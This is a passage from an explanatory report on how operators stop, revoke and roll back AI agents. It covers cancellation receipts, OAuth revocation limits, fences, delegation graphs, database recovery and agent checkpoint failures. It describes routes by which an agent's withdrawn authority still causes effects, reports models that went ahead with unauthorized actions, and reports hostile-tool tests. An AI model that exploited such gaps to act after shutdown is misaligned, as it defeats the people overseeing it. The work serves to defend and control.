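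Scripted clients that repeated their request or polled the service's stored status did not establish what had happened in any of their eight cases. Clients that made the service query the provider established the outcome in six cases, and the provider had left the other two pending indefinitely. No client caused a second payment, however often it retried. The planner's owner should likewise query the provider instead of sending the deposit again.

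The model allows only one effect per identity, so partial payments and refunds need a richer model. The researchers also assumed in their tests that the provider was truthful, because they had written it themselves.

### Cancelled, revoked, exited, and still able to buy

TrustBound covers one service and one provider, but the planner also has sub-agents and deals with several companies. A careful owner might successfully cancel its tasks, revoke its tokens and kill its process, yet the agent could still cause further effects. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe such a run in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Before the shutdown, the agent reserved something with a provider and queued a message for another program to act on. The receipts for the three shutdown steps were accurate, but none covered the queue, where the message remained. A worker on another machine then picked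 it up and turned the reservation into a purchase.

A cancellation receipt, such as A2A's "canceled" status, may show only that the task was labeled canceled, not that the work has stopped. Under *Tasks* (2025) in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a server that accepts a cancellation must mark the task "cancelled" before it replies, and the task keeps that status even if the work then runs to completion. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Tasks became an extension in the protocol's July 2026 specification. The extension's text does not require the server to stop the work.

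Revoking a token is more forceful. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program into an account without giving it the password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with each request, and often a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out how to cancel both, with several limits:

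- Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but for access tokens the standard only recommends it.
- Some access tokens are self-contained, so a service can verify one without contacting the server that issued it. Unless the two have a separate arrangement, the service may accept a revoked token until it expires.
- News of a revocation can reach some servers later than others.
- The server also returns its success code for an invalid token, so an operator who pastes in the wrong string gets the same reply as one who revoked the right token.

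Short-lived access tokens reduce the problem, since an agent whose refresh token has been revoked can use a ten-minute access token for at most ten more minutes. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request to revoke all of a user's tokens, although revoking access tokens is optional. A success reply means that revocation has begun, and a notice that it has finished is also optional.

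Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured what an agent can still do when a revocation has been delivered but isn't enforced everywhere. They used eight gateways, programs that check an agent's authority before passing its calls to a file store or a database. Two receivers each relayed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers cut one receiver off from its four. That receiver still saved and acknowledged the revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls still took effect. The cut-off gateways handled exactly those 112 calls, so the number follows from the test layout and is not an estimate of how often such faults occur. With a live agent that could react to refusals, working revocation blocked all 31 of its later calls, while the fault let through 344 calls that made 145 changes. Liu and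 colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation and a separate check of the files and databases has found no new effect during a set period.

Even if every server revokes a permission promptly, a request that has already passed its permission check can still take effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated this with Kafka, software that passes records between programs. A request was held after passing the check, and it still wrote its record after every server in the group had applied the revocation. Adding a gate fixed this path by delaying confirmation of the revocation until earlier requests had finished. NATS, another messaging system, can show no stored or pending messages while a program that has already received a message can still publish the result.

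Another remedy is to check the agent's authority again at the moment of commit. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and in the other 5, it stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. Leaving this check to the model would be unwise. In tests of five models, timely notice of a change prevented nearly all unauthorized effects with GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Without notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when looking up the approval would have revealed the change.

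Full quiescence can also be more than an operator needs. If the firm still wants the hotel, and the pending request fixes the payee, the amount and the booking, the deposit can safely arrive after the shutdown. Santos-Grueiro calls this weaker condition effect closure, meaning that nothing outstanding can cause an effect the principal would reject. Effect closure depends on the ability to tie a request to exactly what somebody approved. GitHub's own interface can block a merge if the code has changed since the review, but the agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option and could merge a version nobody had reviewed.

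### One cut, many fences

Zhu and Wang propose a shutdown procedure that covers the queue as well as the agent. It starts from an original grant of authority, called a root, such as the firm's permission for the planner to organise the outing. The tokens, subtasks, timers and queued messages that the planner creates with that permission depend on the root. A ledger gives each root a version number, called an epoch.

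1. **Cut the root.** The ledger retires the current epoch in one indivisible step, after which nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The same step freezes a list of the providers, programs and channels that the old authority can reach, and a list of the messages already sent under it between them.
2. **Raise a fence at each provider.** When a provider receives the cut, it starts refusing effects under the old epoch. It must also account for old-epoch effects that were outstanding at the cut or that it accepted before its fence went up. Each needs a receipt that places its acceptance before the fence.
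3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the frozen list must have exactly one recorded end. Either a listed recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
4. **Give a verdict.** A separate checker combines the evidence.

The cut alone doesn't stop work that already has authority, because a provider may accept that work before its own fence is up. It also isn't enough for every provider to report that it has nothing left to do. The coach company's system might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the payment firm's system might report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports would be true, but a payment would still follow. Zhu and Wang match messages by identifier instead of comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a total.

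The checker returns one of three verdicts:

- **Not quiescent:** the evidence identifies something that can still act, such as a queued message that will confirm a coach.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence identifies nothing of that kind but has a gap, such as a hotel that hasn't confirmed its fence.
- **Quiescent:** the evidence is complete, and no effect can follow under the old authority anywhere on the list.

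A known danger takes precedence over missing information in the verdict, so the hotel's failure to answer can't hide the coach booking. Waiting longer or using up the retries never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". The procedure doesn't complete the firm's business or reverse effects from before the fences were in place, so if the hotel had already accepted the $200 deposit by then, it still has the money.

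Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on a local ledger with stand-ins for the providers. The most informative cases compared ways of stopping a worker process with an effect to carry out. In both cases with cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but the effect still happened. It also happened after a cut without a fence. In both cases with a cut and a fence, the fence blocked the effect. It also blocked it after a restart and when the process had started before the cut. Since the worker had scheduled the effect before anyone intervened, the difference in outcome comes from the fence.

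All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified, and a separately written checker confirmed the results. The researchers then falsified the recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the cut. Each time, they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would have revealed the change, so the checker had to find the fault in the events themselves. It rejected all 44 falsified runs. This is good evidence that the procedure is logically consistent, but it doesn't show whether any real hotel or bank could supply the receipts.

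### A sub-agent with two principals

Suppose the client has separately authorised the planner's coach-hire sub-agent to arrange travel for its staff, and the sub-agent has passed some of the work to an agent at the coach company. The firm now withdraws the planner's delegation to the sub-agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for who should lose authority. Draw the delegations as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each party to every agent it authorises. Write reach(*G*) for everyone connected by some chain of arrows to an original source of authority. Removing the arrow *e* should take authority away from

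*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

that is, from everyone who had a chain before and has none afterwards. Common shortcuts give a different answer, as Liu, Yu and Jiang's small examples show when the names from the coach booking replace their letters:

| Who authorised the sub-agent | What ends | Who should lose authority | Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planner and client | planner's delegation | nobody | revoke the sub-agent and everyone below it | over-revocation: the client's work stops too |
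| planner only | planner's delegation | sub-agent and coach company's agent | revoke everyone below, but only in the firm's own records | under-revocation: the coach company's agent carries on |
| planner and client | both delegations at once | sub-agent and coach company's agent | work out each withdrawal separately and combine the answers | under-revocation: both carry on |

The last row is easy to get wrong in an emergency. Each withdrawal on its own leaves the other chain intact, so software that handles them one by one reports both times that no agent loses authority. In randomly generated graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tried.

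Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed delegations from workflows they had run in LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals, the agent still had another valid source of authority. Revoking everyone below stopped the agent every time, and the exact rule never did. Revocation limited to one organisation's records missed somebody in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have spread to another organisation. The workflows were controlled examples, so neither count measures how common the problem is. The exact rule also assumes that one valid chain of authority is enough, which would be wrong for a booking that both the firm and the client must approve.

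VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but not what happens to work they have already begun. If the sub-agent ordered a coach on the firm's authority, the client's separate permission doesn't automatically cover that order. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, the order can continue only if the system rebinds it to the client's current grant. In one indivisible step, the system checks that this grant is sufficient by itself and attaches the order to it, leaving the order's contents unchanged. Otherwise the sub-agent could keep using the firm's withdrawn authority because it also works for someone else. Their tests included a successful rebinding and a case where the ledger rejected an attempt to use one principal's authority for a job that needed two.

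### Unlisted routes and providers that can't answer

All these guarantees, like SoundGate's, depend on complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass the controls. If an employee pays the hotel with the company card, TrustBound's journal doesn't change. Nandi and colleagues constructed pairs of histories with identical reports, where one history in each pair also contained a payment made outside the service. Any rule based only on the reports must give both histories the same verdict. Signatures don't help, because they show who made a report, not what it leaves out.

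The firm therefore has to close the other routes in advance, which is hard when the agent has a browser. If the planner can sign in to a hotel's website where the firm's card is saved, it can pay without using the payment service. The firm would have to remove that login or treat the website as another provider that needs a fence.

A small hotel may offer no way to look up pending requests, no fence and no expiry date. Zhu and Wang show that no checker can certify such a provider as closed without sometimes being wrong, because a hotel with a request still waiting can look the same from outside as one with nothing left. The correct verdict is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

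If most hotels and theatres are like this, an operator will rarely see "quiescent". The procedure is still useful because it shows which providers remain unresolved, and some of those cases can be dealt with by ordinary means. Some payment providers, such as Stripe, let a service create a payment that can't move money until the service confirms it. The firm can put its fence before the confirmation, so losing the reply to the first request does no harm. For a deposit already sent, an employee can call the hotel, if whoever answers can see pending payments as well as completed ones. Until the firm gets an answer, it can keep $200 in reserve in case the payment goes through.

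## How databases and distributed systems undo work

After stopping an agent, its operator may want to restore an earlier version of its records. Database engineers have decades of experience with this, and their methods are very reliable within a single database. Recovery is harder when several programs exchange messages, because restoring one program to an earlier state can make it inconsistent with what the others have recorded. It is harder still when a message has gone to an outside party, such as a hotel, that takes no part in the recovery.

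### All or nothing

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then sign, and the deal binds either all of them or none. A transaction is atomic if all its changes happen or none do, and durable if its effects survive failures once it has committed. Before the commit, the database can abort the transaction and remove its changes. After the commit, only another transaction can alter them, much as an accountant corrects a ledger by adding an entry instead of erasing one.

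Suppose the planning firm keeps the outing's figures in a database. To set aside $200 for the hotel, the database has to subtract $200 from the unspent budget and add it to the hotel line. If the machine crashed between the two steps, $200 would disappear from the books. Databases also make changes in fast memory, which a crash wipes, and copy them to disk later, so after a crash the disk may lack some changes from finished transactions and contain some changes from unfinished ones.

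Write-ahead logging deals with both problems. The database keeps a log, a list of changes in the order they happened, and follows two rules:

- Before a changed page (the block of data that a database reads and writes as a unit) replaces the old version on disk, the information needed to undo the change must be in the log on disk.
- A transaction counts as committed only when all its log records, including the record of the commit, are on disk.

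The first rule lets the database remove unfinished work that reached the disk. The second lets it rebuild finished work that didn't.

### A crash and a recovery

*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method that IBM used, to varying degrees, in DB2 and other systems. ARIES numbers each log record, and each page stores the number of the last record that changed it. The database can compare the two numbers to tell whether a page already contains a given change.

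In the simplified log below, transaction T1 sets aside the hotel deposit. T2, an employee's correction of the guest count, is unfinished when the machine crashes. All six log records from before the crash are on disk, but page B is the only changed page that has been written there.

| Record | Transaction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | checkpoint: no transactions in progress, no changed pages waiting for the disk |
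| 2 | T1 | page A, unspent budget: $5,000 → $4,800 |
| 3 | T2 | page B, guests: 80 → 60 |
| 4 | T1 | page C, hotel: $0 → $200 |
| 5 | T1 | committed |
| 6 | T2 | page D, coach seats: 80 → 60 |
| | | *crash and restart* |
| 7 | T2 | reversal of record 6, coach seats: 60 → 80; next to undo: record 3 |
| 8 | T2 | reversal of record 3, guests: 60 → 80; nothing left to undo |

After the restart, ARIES goes through the log in three passes.

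1. **Analysis.** It reads forward from the checkpoint and finds that T1 committed and T2 didn't. It also lists the pages whose latest changes may be missing from the disk (here all four) and the earliest record that may need repeating, which is record 2.
2. **Redo.** Starting at record 2, it compares each record's number with the number on the page. Pages A, C and D have older numbers, so it repeats changes 2, 4 and 6. Page B already carries the number 3, so it leaves that page alone. The database is now as it was at the moment of the crash, including T2's unfinished work.
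3. **Undo.** It works backwards through the unfinished transactions, reversing record 6 and then record 3, and logs each reversal as it goes.

The database ends up with $4,800 unspent, $200 for the hotel, and 80 guests. The recovery worked perfectly, but the guest count is wrong again and the employee has to redo the correction. ARIES guarantees that each transaction is either complete or absent, and cannot check whether a figure is true.

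Records 7 and 8 are there in case the machine crashes again during the recovery. If it crashes after record 7 reaches the disk, the next redo pass repeats record 7 with the others, and the next undo pass uses it to determine that only record 3 is left to undo. Without these records, a database might reverse the same change twice. That does no harm if the log entry is "set coach seats to 80", but it makes the accounts wrong if the entry is "add $200". Some earlier systems did undo changes repeatedly, or undid their own reversals, and Mohan and colleagues report that this caused "severe problems in real-life customer situations".

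An ARIES checkpoint records which transactions are in progress and which changed pages have not yet been written to disk, which shortens recovery. It does not contain a copy of the data, so if the disk fails, the database has to load its latest backup, however old. It then replays the log from the time of that backup to the present and undoes any unfinished transactions.

Even if the planner's memory had such a log, the firm couldn't simply replay everything except the false guest count, because later entries depend on it. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork to record such dependencies, so that a correction could spread to every transaction that had used the wrong value. The expected overhead discouraged most people who looked at the proposal, and Graham Wood showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

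### When one transaction has read another's work

Dependencies cause trouble even over a few seconds, if one transaction reads a value that another has written but not yet committed. Suppose two transactions run in this order:

1. T3 records a $3,000 payment from the client, which raises the unspent budget from $4,800 to $7,800.
2. T4 reads the figure of $7,800 and approves a supper for $6,000.
3. T3 aborts, because somebody had entered the same payment twice. The budget returns to $4,800.

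T4 has approved the supper based on money that was never there. If T4 hasn't committed, the database can abort it too, along with any transaction that has read T4's approval, any that has read from those, and so on. This is called a cascading abort. If T4 has already committed, the database has no correct option. Undoing T4 would violate durability, and keeping it would preserve a decision based on a figure that was never committed.

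A schedule is the order in which the steps of several transactions run. It is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction whose values it read has committed. This schedule would be recoverable if T4 waited for T3 to commit first, but T4 would still have to abort when T3 did. To prevent such cascading aborts, the database must hide each new value until the transaction that wrote it commits. It usually does this with locks, which make other transactions wait.

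Locks suit transactions that last a second or two, but an event planner that locked the budget while arranging an outing would stop anyone else from using it for weeks. Long transactions also raise the risk of deadlock, where two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. Gray reports that deadlocks appear to increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so transactions twice as large would deadlock 16 times as often.

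Gray's example of a job that doesn't fit the usual transaction model is a travel agent booking flights, a car and a hotel with different companies. He suggests holding locks only while a transaction is actively making changes, an approach close to the later saga, which splits a long job into short transactions with a planned reversal for each. Other transactions can then see and build on unfinished work, so the database must be able to undo one transaction without damaging another. This is possible when the changes are additions or subtractions. If transaction T5 adds $200 to a budget, T6 adds $50 and T5 then aborts, subtracting $200 leaves T6's $50 in place, while restoring the figure from before T5 would wipe out both. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far this method could be generalised. It doesn't work when one transaction replaces a guest count and another uses the new count to order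 supper.

### Saving several processes at once

The planner and its two sub-agents are separate processes, each with its own saved state, and they work together by sending messages. To restore all three, the firm needs saved states that are consistent with each other. Saving them at exactly the same instant would ensure this, but separate machines have no common clock precise enough for that.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how recording parts of a system at different times can produce a false record. In its example, two processes, *p* and *q*, pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records *p* while it holds the token, and records the channel after *p* has sent it, the combined record shows two tokens, one at *p* and one on its way to *q*. If the observer records the channel before *p* sends the token, and records *p* afterward, the record shows none.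 If the token were a $200 payment, the record would show either $400 or nothing.

Let *n* be the number of messages *p* had sent along the channel when the observer recorded *p*, and *n*′ the number it had sent when the observer recorded the channel. The first record has *n* < *n*′ and the second has *n* > *n*′. A correct record needs *n* = *n*′. On the receiving side, let *m* and *m*′ be the numbers of messages *q* had received when the observer recorded *q* and the channel. These must also be equal. No channel can deliver more messages than it has been given, so *n*′ ≥ *m*′, and therefore

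*n* ≥ *m*.

A consistent cut takes one point from each process's history such that no process's record shows the receipt of a message that the sender's record doesn't show as sent. A message recorded as received but never sent is called an orphan message, and it makes the cut inconsistent. Consistency does allow messages that are recorded as sent but not yet received. These are in transit, and a complete snapshot includes them.

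Chandy and Lamport's procedure finds a consistent cut without stopping the work. It assumes that each channel delivers every message in the order sent.

1. One process saves its state and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, along each of its outgoing channels.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it saves its own state before reading anything else. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
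3. On every other incoming channel, each process records the messages that arrive after it saved its state and before that channel's marker. Those messages were in transit.

The resulting snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same moment. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that this is acceptable because a restored state only has to be one that could have occurred in a run without failures and agree with what the outside world has seen.

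### The domino effect

If each process saves its state independently, the saved states may be inconsistent with one another. In this example, each of the planner's processes saves one checkpoint at 9:00, before any messages are sent, and another later that morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | The planner asks the coach agent for quotes. |
| 9:15 | The coach agent saves a checkpoint. |
| 9:20 | The coach agent sends the mail agent a pick-up time for the guests. |
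| 9:25 | The mail agent saves a checkpoint. |
| 9:30 | The mail agent sends the planner a guest's reply. |
| 9:35 | The planner saves a checkpoint. |
| 9:40 | The mail agent crashes. |

The mail agent goes back to its 9:25 checkpoint, saved before it sent the guest's reply. The planner's 9:35 checkpoint includes that reply, so the planner has to go back to 9:00, before it asked for quotes. The coach agent's 9:15 checkpoint includes that request, so the coach agent goes back to 9:00 too. That undoes its 9:20 message with the pick-up time, which the mail agent's 9:25 checkpoint includes, so the mail agent also has to return to 9:00. In this chain of rollbacks, called the domino effect, all three agents lose their work since 9:00, even though each had saved a later checkpoint.

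Coordinating checkpoints prevents this. If the three processes had saved a consistent cut at 9:25, the crash would have undone 15 minutes of their work. In the simplest method, one process signals the others to stop sending messages, save their states and wait until all have finished. Other methods attach a little information to ordinary messages, which the receiver uses to determine when to save an extra checkpoint.

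Another approach is to log events and replay them. It assumes that a process is predictable between unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, so a process that starts from its last checkpoint and receives the same events in the same order will reach the same state. For an event *e*, let Depend(*e*) be the set of processes whose state depends on it, Log(*e*) the set that hold a copy of its log entry in memory, and Stable(*e*) the statement that the entry is on storage that survives failures. No surviving process becomes an orphan, dependent on an event that nobody can reproduce, if

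¬Stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*).

Until an event's log entry is safely stored, every process that the event has affected must hold a copy. The most cautious systems store the entry before the event can affect anything, which makes recovery simple but slows normal work. Optimistic systems store it later, so a crash may force healthy processes to roll back. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so an agent that relied on replay would have to log the model's answers and reuse them.

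### Messages that leave the system

All these methods assume that every affected process can roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues represent everything that can't as one special process, the outside world, which never fails and never rolls back. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has given a customer. This creates the output commit problem, which is that before the system sends a message to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails later.

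Suppose the planner is about to confirm 60 places with the caterer, based on guests' replies that the mail agent collected. Saving only the planner's state isn't enough, because if the mail agent later crashed and lost the replies, the planner might have to roll back to a point before the confirmation to keep the two consistent. The caterer would then be preparing a supper that the planner had no record of ordering. Coordinated checkpoints delay the confirmation, because all the processes must first save a consistent cut, whereas cautious logging lets it go at once because everything that led to it is already in storage. Each incoming message is usually stored before the program acts on it, since the caterer may not be able to repeat a reply exactly.

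Gray had drawn a similar line within transactions in 1981. He sorted actions into three kinds:

- **Unprotected actions** need no undoing, such as writing notes in a temporary file.
- **Protected actions** are ones the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts, such as changing the guest count in the database.
- **Real actions** can't be undone once done. His examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

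Gray used the story of Theseus to illustrate the difference between actions that can be undone and actions that can't. Theseus unrolled a ball of string on his way into the labyrinth and followed it back out. The string worked as a log and let him undo his journey, but he couldn't undo killing the Minotaur.

His rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. The database logs each one for later and discards the list if the transaction aborts. If a crash interrupts the database while it is carrying out the actions after the commit, it may have to go through the list again, so each action has a sequence number that identifies duplicates. Payment services now accept idempotency keys for the same purpose.

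Deferral works well for an email that nobody needs to answer before the plan is complete, but not for an action whose result determines the next step. The planner can't set the coach's arrival time until the theatre has confirmed the performance, so it has to send the theatre a real request before the rest of the plan is settled.

Solving the output commit problem also doesn't make it safe to roll an agent back on purpose. The survey is about crashes, after which the goal is to recover as much recent work as possible. An operator who rolls back a faulty agent wants to discard recent work, and can choose a checkpoint from before the caterer's order even if the system stored that order carefully.

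### A restored server that reused old numbers

Microsoft's Active Directory, which organisations use to manage user accounts, computers and passwords, shows what can happen when somebody restores one machine without notifying the others. Servers called domain controllers each hold a copy of this information and send one another their changes. Each controller labels its changes with increasing update sequence numbers, and its database has an identifier called an invocation ID. The other controllers record the highest number they have received from each database, so they only need to request later changes.

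Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* works through a case with three controllers, DC1, DC2 and DC3.

1. An administrator creates ten user accounts on DC1, as changes 1 to 10. DC2 and DC3 receive them.
2. The administrator saves an image of DC1's disk.
3. DC1 makes changes 11 to 50: ten password resets, ten new users, ten new computer accounts and ten new security groups. DC2 and DC3 receive these too.
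4. DC1 fails, and the administrator copies the old image back. DC1 restarts with changes 1 to 10 and the same invocation ID as before.

DC2 doesn't send DC1 the 40 missing changes, because its records show that they came from DC1. DC1 then reuses the numbers 11 to 50 for its next 40 changes. DC2 and DC3 already have changes with those numbers from DC1's database, so they never collect the new ones. Copying works normally again from number 51 onwards, but DC1 still lacks the old 40 changes, and DC2 and DC3 still lack the new 40. The monitoring tools report no errors, but some people occasionally can't sign in when DC1 handles the request and has an old password or no account for them.

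Restoring a controller in the supported way gives its database a new invocation ID. Its partners can then tell new changes from old ones with the same numbers and send it the changes it lacks. Controllers can also detect the fault afterwards. If a number that a partner has already acknowledged reappears under the same invocation ID, the controller logs event 2095 and stops accepting password changes. According to Microsoft's *31 days of our favorite things*, it also stops sending changes to other controllers and receiving changes from them.

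Virtual machines made the mistake much easier to make. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a program called a hypervisor, and an administrator can return it to an earlier snapshot with a few clicks. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* describes a safeguard introduced in Windows Server 2012. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine a generation identifier and changes it when somebody restores a snapshot. The domain controller keeps a copy of the identifier in its own database, so after a rollback the restored copy no longer matches the hypervisor's. When the controller detects the mismatch, it takes a new invocation ID before it commits any change. It also discards its reserve of identifiers for new accounts, because it might otherwise issue the same one twice.

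The safeguard works because the hypervisor keeps the value outside the recovery boundary, which separates what a checkpoint restores from what it leaves unchanged. If the only copy were on the virtual machine's disk, the snapshot would restore it too, and the rollback would go undetected. The safeguard also relies on whoever restores the machine to change the value. Dell's *NVP-vProxy* describes a backup product that restored domain controllers without changing it, which could bring back the original fault. Microsoft still advises against using snapshots in place of backups.

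An agent that numbers its requests could fail in the same way. Suppose the planner has used the numbers 11 to 50 as idempotency keys for payments, and the firm restores a copy from before number 11. The planner's next payment would go out as number 11, and the payment provider might ignore it as a repeat. Giving the planner a new identity after each restore would prevent this, but the provider could then no longer recognise a genuine repeat of an earlier payment. The new identity also wouldn't restore what the planner had lost. DC1 can recover its missing changes because DC2 and DC3 have complete copies and a procedure for sending them. The hotel and the theatre have records only of their own dealings with the firm, and somebody would have to ask for them.

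## Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

Most agent software can save checkpoints, and an operator can often restore one with a single command. The product's recovery boundary determines what is restored, which may be the agent's record of its work, its files or a whole machine. No product restores outside systems, such as a hotel's bank account or a theatre's seating plan, so the agent resumes with a mixture of old and current information. In tests published in 2026, agents often relied on the outdated information even though the restore had worked as designed.

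### Three recovery boundaries

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and grouped them by what their checkpoints restore.

LangGraph restores framework state, which is its own records of a run. At the end of each round of work, it saves the conversation, the intermediate results and the steps due next. When an operator goes back to a checkpoint, LangGraph reruns every later step, including calls to the model and tools. It does not undo changes the agent has made to files.

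Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, saves a copy of the files in the project folder after each file change or terminal command. It keeps these copies separate from the programmer's version history. The user can restore the files, the task history, or both. The copies do not include running programs or files outside the folder.

E2B supplies agents with sandboxes, which are isolated computers in the cloud. It can save a snapshot of an entire sandbox, including its disk, memory and running programs. To restore the sandbox, the developer starts a new one from the snapshot. The original keeps running after the snapshot is taken, and the developer can start any number of copies from it. A careless restore could therefore leave the planning firm with two planners, both holding the firm's credentials and about to pay the theatre.

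Wu and colleagues give a general formula for what a restore produces. They divide an agent system into parts *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, such as the conversation, the files and each sub-agent. A checkpoint covers a set *K* of these parts and stores a state *s*ᵢ for each of them. If the operator restores it at time *t*, the agent resumes from the configuration

*X* = (*s*ᵢ for every *P*ᵢ in *K*, *ρ*ⱼ for every *P*ⱼ outside *K*, *W*(*t*)).

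Here *ρ*ⱼ is whatever state an uncovered part is in after the restore, and *W*(*t*) is the outside world at that moment.

If the firm restores the planner's ledger on Wednesday afternoon from a checkpoint saved on Monday, the ledger will be two days old, but the sub-agents will still have Wednesday's instructions and the theatre will still be holding 80 seats that the ledger doesn't mention. No uninterrupted run could have produced this combination. Saving a consistent cut would let the firm restore the ledger and the sub-agents to matching states. But restoring even a checkpoint of the whole system would leave *W*(*t*) unchanged, so the theatre would still be holding the seats.

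### Failures after a correct restore

Wu and colleagues identify five kinds of failure that can happen even when the checkpoint is undamaged and the restore function works as documented.

- **Missing internal state:** the checkpoint omits something the agent needs. An agent records that it has checked a configuration file. After a crash the record survives, but the file comes back from an old template that nobody has checked.
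- **Inconsistent state:** the checkpoint combines parts from different moments. An agent repairs a file and tests it, and the restore brings back the test result with the unrepaired file.
- **Changed external state:** the world has moved on. An agent restores a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them has since left.
- **Divergent replay:** repeated work turns out differently. A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time and misses it the second time, so the agent releases the faulty software.
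- **Forgotten external effects:** the agent loses its record of something it has done. It obtains a new credential from a cloud service, forgets it and obtains another, leaving the first one active with nobody keeping track of it.

The researchers also deliberately caused serious failures in three products, using a hostile tool or service that triggered an error at a bad moment. In Hermes, a general-purpose agent, the restore brought back malicious code that the agent had removed, and the agent released it, relying on a scan of the cleaned version. In Cline, a forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox was applied to a real one because the mail service had switched mailboxes since the checkpoint. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments of the same invoice. An accidental error at the wrong moment could cause the same failures.

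### How often restores go wrong

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five products, for a total of 1,735 executions. Most of the tasks were command-line jobs such as repairing software or configuring a system, and the rest included database queries and chores in a simulated household. All the agents used the DeepSeek-v4 model.

Each agent first ran its task to completion. The researchers' software then picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the product's own mechanism and repeated later steps where necessary. To detect divergent replay, it repeated these steps three times. AI agents traced which later steps depended on which earlier ones and reported the failures. The researchers checked every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real.

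The table gives the number of executions with each failure, out of 347 for each product.

| Product | What it restores | Missing internal state | Inconsistent state | Changed external state | Divergent replay | Forgotten external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | framework state | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | framework state | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | files | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
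| Cline | files | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | whole machine | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All, out of 1,735 | | 1,166 | 489 | 198 | 1,174 | 40 |

Saving files as well as notes still left some state missing, and it also meant that, after a restore, the agent's record of its work could describe files that no longer existed. This can happen in Cline because the user can restore files and task history separately, and in Hermes because it restores the chosen files but takes the conversation back by only one turn. E2B avoids both problems by saving the disk and memory together, but about half of its executions still diverged on replay because the model made different choices the second time.

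The timing of the checkpoints affected these figures, so they can't be used to rank the products by safety. CrewAI, for example, shows no cases of changed external state because it saved its checkpoint at the start of a task, before the agent had read any external state. The figures also don't measure how often a restore does damage, because Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could change the outcome of the task, and they restored agents that had finished normally. However, they tried to exploit a sample of 30 failures and succeeded every time, so the mismatches can have practical consequences.

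Forgotten external effects were rare mainly because few benchmark tasks had a lasting effect through an outside service. Most changed local files, databases or simulated environments. An event-planning agent spends much of its time sending messages, making bookings and paying people, so the figure of 40 in 1,735 is a poor guide to its risk.

Wu and colleagues tested checkpoint recovery with 96 workflows, of which 30 made a payment, 31 sent a message and 35 created or changed a resource. Each workflow had one version that acted and then saved a record of the action, and another that saved the record first. The researchers interrupted every run between the two steps and resumed it from the latest checkpoint.

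When the agent acted before recording the action, it failed in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically because it found no record of the action and repeated it. When it recorded the action first, it failed in 93, because it found a record of something it had never done and skipped it. For the planner's deposit, these failures would mean paying the hotel twice or not at all. The interruption always came at the worst possible moment, so these rates can't be used to predict how often an ordinary crash would cause trouble. The results do show that changing the order of the two steps only changes the kind of mistake. To avoid both mistakes, the agent needs help from the outside service, such as support for idempotency keys.

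Some mismatches are easier to prevent. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when they were read, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the planner's ledger contains "pay the theatre tomorrow" and the firm restores it two days later, the deadline shifts by two days without any warning. Writing the date and time instead is an easy fix. More exact instructions for the next step would also reduce divergent replay, because they leave the model fewer choices.

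### Requests that change on the second attempt

An idempotency key, such as a payment's reference number, prevents a duplicate only if the agent sends the same key again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language model may write the request differently after a restore. Even with random sampling turned off, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output.

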